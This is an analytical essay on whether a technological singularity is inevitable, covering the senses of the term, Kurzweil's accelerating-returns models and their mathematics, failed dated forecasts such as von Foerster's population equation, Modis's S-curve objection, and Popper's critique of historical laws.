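# Is the technological singularity inevitable? The arguments and the philosophical objections

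## What it means to call the singularity inevitable

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technology or machine intelligence grows so fast that human affairs as we know them end. Most of the debate concerns when it might come and whether it would be good, but some writers hold that it must come. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, attributes this view to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and paraphrases him as holding that an exponential trend in technology proves the singularity "not just likely but inevitable". Whether this view is right depends first on what "singularity" and "inevitable" mean, and writers have used both words loosely.

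### Three senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician, about how technology was advancing ever faster. This made it look as if humanity was nearing "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on as before. His account of the conversation is a single sentence, and it describes only an appearance. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science, which is hard to reconcile with reading him as a believer in unstoppable acceleration.

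A separate idea concerned machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, reports that Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that the statistician I. J. Good was already describing a runaway of machine intelligence in 1959. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called this an "intelligence explosion," in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones.

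Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reprints his recollection that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and also his January 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*. In the *Omni* piece he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He later insisted that von Neumann had meant something slightly different, because Vinge's singularity had to be caused by the creation of something smarter than a human being. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, lists four ways this could happen: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Kurzweil popularised the idea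 and returned the emphasis to the speed of change. *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted all this into three schools and gave each a modest claim and a strong one.

| Sense | Modest claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
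| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, artificial intelligence included. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before. | Only an equally intelligent mind could foresee what such minds will do, so the future after their arrival is absolutely unpredictable. |
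| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that technology has improved can go on to improve the technology. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence. |

The modest claims support one another, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong ones tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, is predicting events that are unpredictable according to the horizon view. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take over the work, which contradicts the explosion view. So a writer who calls "the singularity" inevitable in all three strong senses is predicting a future that cannot happen.

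There is no such conflict between unpredictability and inevitability. One can be certain of reaching a wall without knowing what stands behind it.

### Six senses of "inevitable"

Historians ran into trouble with this vocabulary long ago. *Determinism in History*, an encyclopedia entry, counts at least three fundamentally different senses in which people have called historical events necessary. For the singularity it helps to separate six claims, which run roughly from the least demanding to the most:

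- Probable: a singularity will very likely occur.
- Conditionally certain: if computing keeps improving and rivals keep competing, a singularity will occur.
- Determined: the past and the laws of nature together fix that a singularity will occur.
- Robust: a singularity occurs on nearly every course that events could take.
- Fated: a singularity will occur whatever anyone does.
- Destined: a singularity is the end towards which history runs, and events take the course they do because it leads there.

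The claims are ordered by how much must be true of the world for each to hold. Not every claim implies the one before it, and much of the confusion comes from assuming that each does.

In their more careful statements, several of the classic authors claim only that the singularity is probable. Vinge (2005) told a conference that it was "not at all a sure thing", merely the most likely future short of a catastrophe. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he worked through futures in which it never arrives because nobody learns to write the software. In his best-known passage, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but that such a machine was only "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against Good's estimate but doesn't affect his conditional claim.

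In 1993 Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because competition would drive the work on even if every government feared the result. He called the event an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities in technology. But in the same paper he conceded that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed. In that case, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and there might never be a singularity. Evidence of fierce competition helps to show that people will build whatever they can, but it doesn't show that a singularity is possible. Someone could therefore be nearly sure of Vinge's conditional and still think the event unlikely.

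Conditions of this everyday kind never strictly guarantee anything, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that a set of ordinary events ensures a later one only if nothing interferes, and the list of things that might interfere is endless. In its example, a man is going to the fridge for a beer while an asteroid is heading for his house. Determinism avoids this problem by including everything. It holds that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterward. No trend in computing is evidence for such a general thesis, and philosophers and physicists still disagree about whether it is true.

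Determinism would be of little use to a believer in the singularity. If determinism holds, whatever happens was always going to happen, whether or not that includes a singularity, so nobody can work out from it which future is ours. *Inevitability in History* (1971) makes the related point that saying one event made a later one inevitable presupposes that both occurred. Historians can usually take that for granted, but a writer who says the same about a future singularity has assumed what is in dispute.

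When most people say that some invention was bound to come, they probably mean that its arrival was robust, which is different from its being determined. In *Historical contingency*, the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposed measuring robustness by sensitivity to initial conditions, so that an outcome is more necessary the less it depends on the details of how things started. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, while a tiny difference in where a marble is released on a sharp ridge decides which side it rolls down. Both marbles may follow the same deterministic laws, but only the resting place in the bowl is robust. An outcome can also be robust in a world with real chance. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* frames the issue as whether all or most possible paths converge on one result, and separates this from whether the world is deterministic.

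Vinge describes four routes to superhuman intelligence and offers their number as a reason for confidence, because if one fails, others remain. The strength of this argument depends on whether the routes can fail independently. Vinge himself says that three of the four depend on better computer hardware, so one obstacle in hardware would block all three.

Even a very robust singularity would not be fated. If a rival were always ready to continue the work that a laboratory abandoned, almost no single decision would prevent the singularity, but it would still depend on what people do and would not happen if they all stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines fatalism, by contrast, as the thesis that events will happen no matter what we do, and traces the guarantee to gods, divine foreknowledge or some purpose in the universe, rather than to causes and laws. Vinge was not a fatalist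 in this sense. Directly after calling the singularity inevitable, he wrote that humans are its initiators and have the freedom to set its initial conditions.

A fated event may serve no purpose. Calling it destiny adds a purpose, and with it a different kind of explanation, in which the end explains the steps that lead to it. Kurzweil uses the word when he calls the spread of intelligence through all matter "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess finds in Kurzweil a predetermined end of history like those of Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Bess rejects it because the human future looks frighteningly open to him. It is unclear how literally Kurzweil means the word, since about a page earlier he writes that the singularity will also amplify our destructive inclinations, "so its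 full story has not yet been written". In any case, convergence alone would not establish a purpose. The marble reaches the bottom of the bowl from every side, but it does not do so for a purpose. Ben-Menahem considers it a merit of her account that it allows for tendencies in history without appealing to purposes.

### A trilemma about the concept

All six claims contain the word "singularity", so they all fail if the word is defective. A trilemma published in the philosophical literature in 2023 is meant to show that it is. According to the argument, the concept has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense, and none of the three is acceptable. Its immediate target is the view that a singularity is likely soon, which is weaker than any claim that one must occur.

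Taken literally, a singularity is a point near which a function grows without limit, as 1/*x* does when *x* approaches zero. The equations for the centre of a black hole have such a point, and so does a simple formula for water circling a drain, which gives infinite speed at the exact middle. These infinities probably occur only in theory. Some descriptions of the technological singularity have the same form. If machines double their own speed after two years, again after one, then after six months and so on, the intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). The machines would have to complete infinitely many doublings in that time, which is physically impossible.

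Taken metaphorically, "singularity" means a radical, technology-driven transformation of civilisation before the middle of the century. The case for such a transformation rests on accelerating trends, but the trilemma's proponent objects that the data fit an S-shaped curve as well as they fit a continuing exponential. An S-shaped curve starts out like an exponential and then levels off. If the word has no meaning at all, claims that use it are meaningless too. The proponent recommends dropping the concept, but grants that machines of superhuman intelligence might still arrive.

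David Chalmers, a philosopher somewhat sympathetic to the idea of a singularity, had already accepted that physical limits rule out infinite growth. For him it is enough that machines might go far beyond human levels in a short time. The proponent answers that this position must still be either literal or metaphorical. That answer seems too quick, because a process can follow a steep curve a long way and stop short of infinity, and describing it as very fast, finite growth is neither an artefact of mathematics nor a metaphor. Kurzweil says outright that growth rates stay finite, and Vinge says that a singularity need not be a place where anything becomes infinite.

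Another reply is that innovation is unpredictable, so some new technology may continue the exponential trend when silicon reaches its limits. The proponent answers that if nobody can tell what is coming, nobody has grounds for saying that a singularity is likely soon. This is a good answer, and it is even stronger against the claim that a singularity is inevitable. The economist Robin Hanson instead widens the word "singularity" to cover any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, which makes the Industrial Revolution a singularity too. The proponent compares him to Humpty Dumpty, who made words mean whatever he chose. A defender might also replace the argument from trends with another, though the proponent finds it difficult to imagine one as influential. However, Good's argument from machine design and Vinge's from competition are both available, and neither requires a smooth curve.

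The larger difficulty is that the trilemma does not show that the word "singularity" is meaningless. On the metaphorical branch, the data cannot decide between two hypotheses, which implies that both hypotheses mean something. The trilemma does give reasons to doubt that acceleration will continue and to stop talking about infinity.

### Which event is supposed to be inevitable

The word "singularity" can easily cover several events. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, answers the charge that the idea is incoherent by arguing that all careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But a person can accept some of these without the rest. The physicist Eric Chaisson, as Eden reports, expects acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the step would matter no more than earlier rises in complexity. The AI researcher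 Paul Christiano, according to a forum answer headed *What are the differences between a singularity*, thinks an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff, a gradual transition instead of a sudden jump. If he is right, the explosion Good described would happen without an abrupt break in history.

Eden adds that the term can refer to machines becoming superintelligent or to human beings doing so by merging with their technology. The difference affects what counts as evidence, since a proof that no machine can think would refute the first version but would not rule out superintelligence through biological enhancement of the brain. Unless defenders of inevitability specify beforehand which event they mean, they can switch to another version whenever one is challenged, and no result would count against their claim.

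Dates matter in the same way, since no amount of waiting can disprove a claim that something will happen "eventually". Vinge was unusually specific, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if the singularity failed to arrive, hardware performance would level off because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. Kurzweil made many dated forecasts for particular technologies, but his definition of the singularity is harder to test. It sets no threshold for how rapid change must be or how deep its impact, so two people who agreed on every fact about 2050 could still disagree about whether the singularity had happened.

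## Extrapolation from an accelerating past

The best-known argument for an inevitable singularity is that technology has improved at an increasing pace for as long as anyone can trace it, and so will continue to do so until the pace amounts to a singularity. This argument works only if the historical record shows the right kind of acceleration and whatever caused it keeps operating. Kurzweil tried to establish both conditions.

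### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, produces more capable methods for the next stage to use. Engineers design chips on computers, for example, so faster chips give them better design tools. Progress therefore adds a percentage to what exists instead of a fixed amount, and growth by a constant percentage is exponential. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, which speeds progress further. Kurzweil infers that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

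Kurzweil agrees that no single technique can improve forever. A "paradigm", his word for one approach to a problem, follows an S-curve and levels off as its potential runs out. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, expects a successor because research money flows into possible replacements as a paradigm matures, and one of them usually has a niche market already. Around 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still maintain the vacuum, manufacturers were already putting transistors into portable radios. Each replacement starts a new S-curve, and together the S-curves form a continuing exponential.

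Kurzweil's main evidence comes from computing. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. This is a broader measure than the number of transistors on a chip, the subject of Moore's law. He counted Moore's law as the fifth paradigm of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. His points curved upwards on a graph that shows exponential growth as a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

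The argument is weakest where it assumes that each paradigm will have a successor. Feedback makes engineers better at searching for one, and money gives them a reason to search, but neither guarantees that one exists. The four past replacements are some evidence that it does, but four is a small sample.

Kurzweil also applies the law to technical progress as a whole, whose rate he says doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Doubling every decade for a century gives about 15,000, and Kurzweil may get more because he thinks the acceleration is itself speeding up. The larger problem is that nobody has a unit for a "year of progress", so the claim can't be checked like one about calculations per dollar.

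### The mathematics of the 2001 model

The essay includes a small model of computing. *V* is computing power per dollar, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

*V* = *C*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *C*₂*V*

Kurzweil writes the second line as an integral starting at time zero. Read literally, that makes knowledge zero at the start and therefore zero for ever, so the model needs an initial stock of knowledge, *W*₀. Putting the first line into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *cW*, where *c* = *C*₁*C*₂. Knowledge then grows at the constant rate *c*, and the solution is

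*W* = *W*₀·exp(*ct*)

where exp(*x*) means 2.718… raised to the power *x*. This is ordinary exponential growth, and *V* grows in the same way. Kurzweil calls it a "regular Moore's Law".

To get acceleration, he adds spending on computation, *N*, which grows exponentially on its own account. If *N* starts at 1 and grows at rate *k*, then *N* = exp(*kt*). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computation that people buy, *N* times *V*, so

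d*W*/d*t* = *c*·exp(*kt*)·*W*

The growth rate of knowledge is no longer constant. At time *t* it is *c*·exp(*kt*), and adding up these rates from zero to *t* gives

*W* = *W*₀·exp[(*c*/*k*)(exp(*kt*) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, with one exponential inside the exponent of another. Differentiating it gives the equation above, and as *k* shrinks towards zero it becomes the ordinary exponential.

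The essay instead gives *V* = *C*a·(*C*b^(*C*c·*t*))^(*C*d·*t*). Multiplying the exponents gives *C*a·*C*b^(*C*c·*C*d·*t*²), an exponential in *t* squared. Its growth rate rises linearly from zero, whereas the model's growth rate starts at *c* and rises exponentially. The printed formula is therefore neither a solution of the model nor a double exponential, although Kurzweil calls it one. The error doesn't damage his case, since the correct solution grows even faster. A more serious weakness is the assumption that a given amount of computation always yields the same proportional increase in knowledge, however much people have already discovered.

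### The fitted curve and later hardware

For his forecasts Kurzweil used a separate curve, which he fitted to the twentieth-century machines. With his constants simplified, it is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This one is a true double exponential. It gives the following values:

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
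| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2025 | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 11 months |

Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations per second per connection). He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and the curve reaches that level late that year.

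Actual hardware fell well short of the curve. Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 at $1,999 and rated it at about 105 trillion calculations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That is about 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, roughly a thousandth of the curve's value for 2025 and, at the same price, about one two-thousandth of its value for 2026.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Kurzweil, because his figures from 2000 onwards assume the simpler calculations of artificial neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper. Nvidia gives the card a far higher rating for 4-bit neural-network operations, 3,352 trillion per second, but this still falls short of the curve by a factor of about 30 in 2025 and 65 in 2026. Allowing for inflation since 2001 would narrow the gaps by less than a factor of two, while including the cost of the rest of the computer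 would widen them.

Between the curve's value for 2000 and the card's 32-bit rating, speed per dollar doubled about every 21 months, or every 15 or 16 months using the 4-bit rating. Computing thus kept improving exponentially, but without the shrinking doubling time that distinguishes Kurzweil's law from a regular Moore's law. Artificial intelligence did not necessarily fall behind by the same factor, because developers also bought far more hardware and improved their algorithms, and speed per dollar measures neither.

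### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Exponential and double exponential curves have a finite value at every date. Kurzweil accepts this, and in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), his reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, he also agrees that an exponential looks the same everywhere. The mathematics therefore does not determine a date for his singularity. Someone has to decide how much computing power counts as transformative and then read off when the curve reaches that level.

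Some other formulas do pick out a date. Suppose that the growth rate of some quantity *x* rises as *x* gets larger:

d*x*/d*t* = *a*·*x*^(1 + *e*)

Here *a* is a positive constant and *e* is a number that measures the strength of the feedback. If *e* is zero, the equation describes an ordinary exponential. If *e* is greater than zero, the solution is

*x* = *x*₀·(1 − *egt*)^(−1/*e*)

where *x*₀ is the starting value and *g* is the initial growth rate. The bracket shrinks to zero when *t* = 1/(*eg*), and at that moment *x* becomes infinite. This is a finite-time singularity. With *e* = 1 and initial growth of 2% a year, it comes after 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25, while an ordinary exponential starting at 2% would take about 35 years for every doubling. With *e* = 0.5, the infinity comes after 100 years.

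A modest error in *e* can therefore move the date by decades, and *e* is hard to estimate from a short record. After ten years, the quantity with *e* = 1 has grown by 25% and the ordinary exponential by 22%. No population or economy can become infinite, so the forecast cannot come true as written. If the formula describes the past correctly, growth must depart from it before the forecast date, but the formula does not show whether that departure will be a transformation, a collapse or an uneventful slowdown.

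### What happened to the dated forecasts

People have been making such forecasts for more than a century. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended the law to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

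A more famous forecast appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, gathered 24 estimates of the world's population over the past two thousand years. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but the three suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population handles its environment better and grows faster. They fitted the formula

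*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This is growth with *e* very close to 1. The uncertainty they gave for the date, as International Business Times UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes, was plus or minus five and a half years. They named Friday 13 November 2026 as the day on which the population would become infinite, and calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the evidence of his own time.

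The formula predicted the world's population well for decades. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the actual population began to fall behind it only around 1993. But the growth rate had peaked long before, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and has since halved, according to an essay on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By 1993 the formula implied growth of 2.9% a year, well above that peak, though its totals were still close to the actual population. For the start of 2020 it gives 27 billion people, when there were fewer than 8 billion. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported that the predicted day passed without the catastrophe.

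The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Dean Spears, an economic demographer, explained in the same article that the boom came mostly from falling death rates among children. That decline also helped end the boom, because death rates can fall only so far and parents tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. Von Foerster and his two colleagues never claimed that the outcome was inevitable. Their forecast applied only if the population kept growing as before, and they recommended halving the birth rate to prevent that outcome.

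The economist David Roodman applied the same kind of mathematics to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His model adds random shocks, so it yields a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) found that an explosion was "essentially inevitable" given the output of 2019, with a median date of 2047. In a later version, Roodman (2026) calls it "all but inevitable" and reports that most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions.

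Roodman's analysis is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring whether a singularity is inevitable. Nearly all the futures that his fitted equation generates explode, but this makes an explosion nearly inevitable only if the equation continues to describe the world. Roodman himself finds an infinite economy implausible. When he adds natural resources that production can use up, the infinities disappear and an explosion can turn into an implosion. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability, a much weaker claim than that a singularity must come. He also acknowledges that the model has trouble with the steady growth of recent decades.

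The demographic transition is a plausible explanation for that steadiness. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though world output accelerated over the past 10,000. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. The forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* similarly argues that if new ideas become harder to find, even steady growth needs a growing population, so it is no surprise that growth has not sped up since 1880. The demographic transition, which made von Foerster's forecast fail, is therefore also a reason to doubt Roodman's date. Advanced AI might restore the loop by doing the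 work of additional people, but fitting a curve to past growth cannot establish that AI can do this.

The most ambitious forecasts extrapolate from the history of life or even of the universe. Forecasters list milestones such as the first cells, agriculture and the internet, usually in hindsight, and measure how the intervals between them shrink. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) re-analyses two such lists, one that Kurzweil took from the physicist Theodore Modis and another by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev, 2017) gives 2004 as the singularity date implied by Panov's approach. For the Kurzweil–Modis list, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2022) fits a rate of 2.054/*x*^1.003 milestones a year, where *x*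 is the number of years left before 2029.

The formula can be tested before 2029. It implies four or five milestones between 2000 and 2026, with one every eighteen months by the end of that period. The list has only three milestones for the five centuries from the Renaissance to 1900, so the new ones would have to be events on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Even someone who counted smartphones and large language models would struggle to name five. Some researchers in this tradition do not expect the curve to continue. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* anticipates that it will bend, as population growth did in the 1960s.

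In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis fitted an exponential to his milestones. It puts the next ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change by about 2023. The curve can reach infinity by a fixed date because it runs over the number of the milestone, not over time, so the ever-shorter intervals add up to only a few years. In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the first three of these milestones appeared. His preferred curve puts the next one around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI and other fields. If the AI of the 2020s counts as a milestone, it came earlier than this curve predicts.

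### The S-curve objection

Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, maintains that all natural growth follows a logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, and that every exponential is therefore the early part of an S-curve. Logistic growth is proportional both to the amount already achieved and to the amount remaining below a ceiling.

Exponential and logistic growth are very hard to tell apart at first. When a logistic process has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*). At 1% of the ceiling the difference is about 1%, which would be lost in the noise of most historical data. At 13% it is 15%, and Modis regards this as the point where the two become clearly distinct. A process with a distant ceiling would therefore be expected to produce a long record of seemingly exponential growth.

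Modis also tried to estimate how far away the ceilings are. Kurzweil had written of the "knee" of an exponential, where growth starts to look explosive. From oil production, population and Moore's law, Modis estimated that the knee comes at 3% to 28% of the ceiling, which leaves room for less than a hundredfold further growth. He concluded that computers would never reach 10²⁵ operations per second, while Kurzweil had forecast 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

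This estimate is much weaker than the general objection. Modis himself shows that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves whenever someone rescales the graph. The knee of population growth falls at 28% of the ceiling if he dates it to 1950, but at 8% if he dates it to the seventeenth century. His estimates of the ceiling are just as unstable, since he got a maximum population of 9 billion from twentieth-century data but 1.75 trillion from the past two thousand years.

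In a reply published alongside Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complains that he had already made the same point about S-curves in his own book. He writes that the law of accelerating returns concerns the price-performance and capacity of information technologies, which grow exponentially across many paradigms even though each paradigm levels off. He therefore considers Modis's examples of saturation, such as car deaths, AIDS cases and nuclear power, irrelevant. He adds that growth in calculations per dollar had not slowed by 2008, and that physics allows further improvement by a factor of trillions.

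Modis had anticipated part of this, noting that a cascade of small S-curves can itself trace out one large S-curve, as happened with the discovery of the stable chemical elements and the spread of Italian railways. Kurzweil calls the point irrelevant because computing has passed smoothly through several paradigms. But progress would also look smooth in the lower half of a large S-curve. Modis, however, has no good evidence of where the large curve would level off. Vinge, in a comment on the same chapter, asks what level of computation and software would be enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. Both sides accept that growth must end somewhere, but this rules out a singularity only if growth ends below that level.

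Kurzweil also narrows the law in his reply. In 2001 he applied it to all of technology and to "any true evolutionary process", and one of his examples was the number of computers connected to the internet. He now objects to counting internet users, because the number of people doing anything must eventually saturate. The narrower law is easier to defend but proves less, because cheap calculation alone doesn't produce intelligence. Kurzweil agrees, and also cites progress in software. Computers solved one production-planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of 43,000 coming from better algorithms and only 1,000 from faster processors. But gains on a well-defined optimisation problem need not carry over to other kinds of software.

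Modis's own forecasts fared no better than the exponential ones. He announced the end of the "Internet rush" and predicted that Internet use would level off at 72% of the population in the United States and about 67% in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected it to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, though he allowed for a new wave of growth later. By 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, about three quarters of all people were online, which would be impossible if use in the rest of the world had stayed near 33%.

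He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to level off at less than eight times its 2012 figure. Intel's largest processor that year had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max, a 2023 processor with built-in graphics, had 92 billion, about thirty times as many. Fitting an S-curve to an unfinished process is also extrapolation, and it requires guessing the ceiling as well as the growth rate.

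### The rising cost of steady progress

Most of this dispute concerns the shape of the curves, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) examines the effort behind them. The density of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, in line with Moore's law, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by about 7% a year. The paper also reports declines in farming and medicine, and finds that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halved roughly every 13 years.

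Kurzweil's model leaves this out, but it is easy to add. Suppose that knowledge helps research less and less as it accumulates, so that new knowledge depends on *W*^(1 − β) instead of *W*, with β a number between 0 and 1:

d*W*/d*t* = *c*·exp(*kt*)·*W*^(1 − β)

The solution is *W*^β = *W*₀^β + (β*c*/*k*)(exp(*kt*) − 1). After a while, *W* grows in proportion to exp(*kt*/β), so the same growing effort that gave Kurzweil a double exponential now yields only an ordinary exponential, as in Moore's law. If the effort stopped growing, knowledge would increase only as a power of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. Effort growing at 7% a year and density at 35% correspond to β = 0.2, so even a modest decline in the usefulness of existing knowledge removes the acceleration.

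On this account, Moore's law depended on companies continuing to add researchers, which they did partly to meet a target the industry had set itself. Machines might one day do the extra research, but the argument would then rest on what those machines can do rather than on the trend.

### What a good fit can support

Forecasters in this field often report how closely their curves match the data. Korotayev's milestone curve has an *R*² of 0.9989, where 1 is a perfect fit. Modis objects to this use of the measure because a nearly flat line and a steep one correlate perfectly, though either would describe the other very badly. On a stricter test, he found that an S-curve fitted American economic output about three times better than Kurzweil's exponential did, despite the exponential's high *R*². Korotayev's data also span about ten powers of ten, a range so wide that an error of a factor of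 two is barely visible on a graph.

The margins of error can also mislead. Von Foerster's five and a half years measured how far the population estimates scattered around the formula, but not the possibility that the formula would stop applying, as it did. Roodman's range of dates has the same limitation, because it accounts for random shocks within the model but not for a change in how the economy works.

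A close fit summarises the past and is a reasonable guide to the near future when nothing better is available. Anyone who predicted in 2001 that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper would have been right. A fit also gives theorists something to explain, and Roodman argues that standard theory accounts more easily for accelerating growth than for constant growth. But a trend, unlike a law of nature, lasts only as long as its causes do. Several formulas can fit the same history and give completely different forecasts, and choosing between them requires knowing the causes. Birth and death rates, for example, showed the change in the population trend about 25 years before the totals did.

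Evidence from trends can therefore make a singularity more probable, and it can support a conditional claim such as "if research effort keeps growing and new paradigms keep turning up, computing will keep improving". It cannot show that a singularity is robust, because the trends describe only the course events actually took.

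## Whether history has laws and future knowledge can be foretold

Kurzweil calls the acceleration of technology a law. If it were a law of nature, its past would be a much better guide to its future than if it were only a trend. But the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that history has no such laws. Popper (1957), in *A Miséria do Historicismo*, the Portuguese translation of *The Poverty of Historicism*, attacks historicism, his term for the view that history follows laws from which people can predict its future. He was writing mainly against thinkers such as Marx, Comte and Mill, but both of his main objections also apply to the claim that a singularity must come.

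### Why a trend is not a law

For Popper, a law covers every case of a certain kind and rules something out, while a statement of a trend only reports that something rose or fell in a particular place and period. His example is population growth, which can continue for thousands of years and then change within decades. He published *The Poverty of Historicism* as a book in 1957, eleven years before the growth rate of the world's population peaked.

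Laws help to explain trends, but only in combination with particular facts, which Popper calls initial conditions. To explain why a thread broke, one needs a law (threads of this kind break under more than one pound) and a particular fact (someone hung two pounds on this one). Suppose astronomers found that all the planets were slowly approaching the sun. Newton's laws would explain this if a thin gas filled the space between the planets and slowed them down, and the trend would continue as long as the gas remained. Popper calls this an explained trend, and he accepts predictions based on one if there is reason to think that the conditions will last.

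Popper rejects the idea of a trend that holds regardless of conditions. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints the passage in which he describes such "absolute trends", which supposedly "carry us irresistibly in a certain direction into the future". He recommends trying to imagine circumstances in which a trend would disappear. Marx's accumulation of the means of production, for instance, would hardly continue in a rapidly shrinking population. Popper complains that the historicist never does this, because he "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change".

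Kurzweil is in a better position than the writers Popper had in mind because he offers an explanation for his trend. He argues that better tools speed up the making of better tools, and that success attracts money. This may explain the trend, but only under certain conditions, including growing research budgets, a supply of new techniques and a chip industry that has not been destroyed or shut down. Kurzweil readily imagines the end of any single technique, but not of the whole succession of techniques, on which his argument depends.

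He could answer that "every evolutionary process accelerates" is a law rather than a trend because it is universal in form. Popper would ask for new cases to test it on, but the evolution of life on Earth, including human society, has happened only once. Observing a single caterpillar, however carefully, does not enable anyone to predict a butterfly. Separate curves for different technologies add less evidence than they seem to, because the technologies belong to one world economy and many rely on the same chips.

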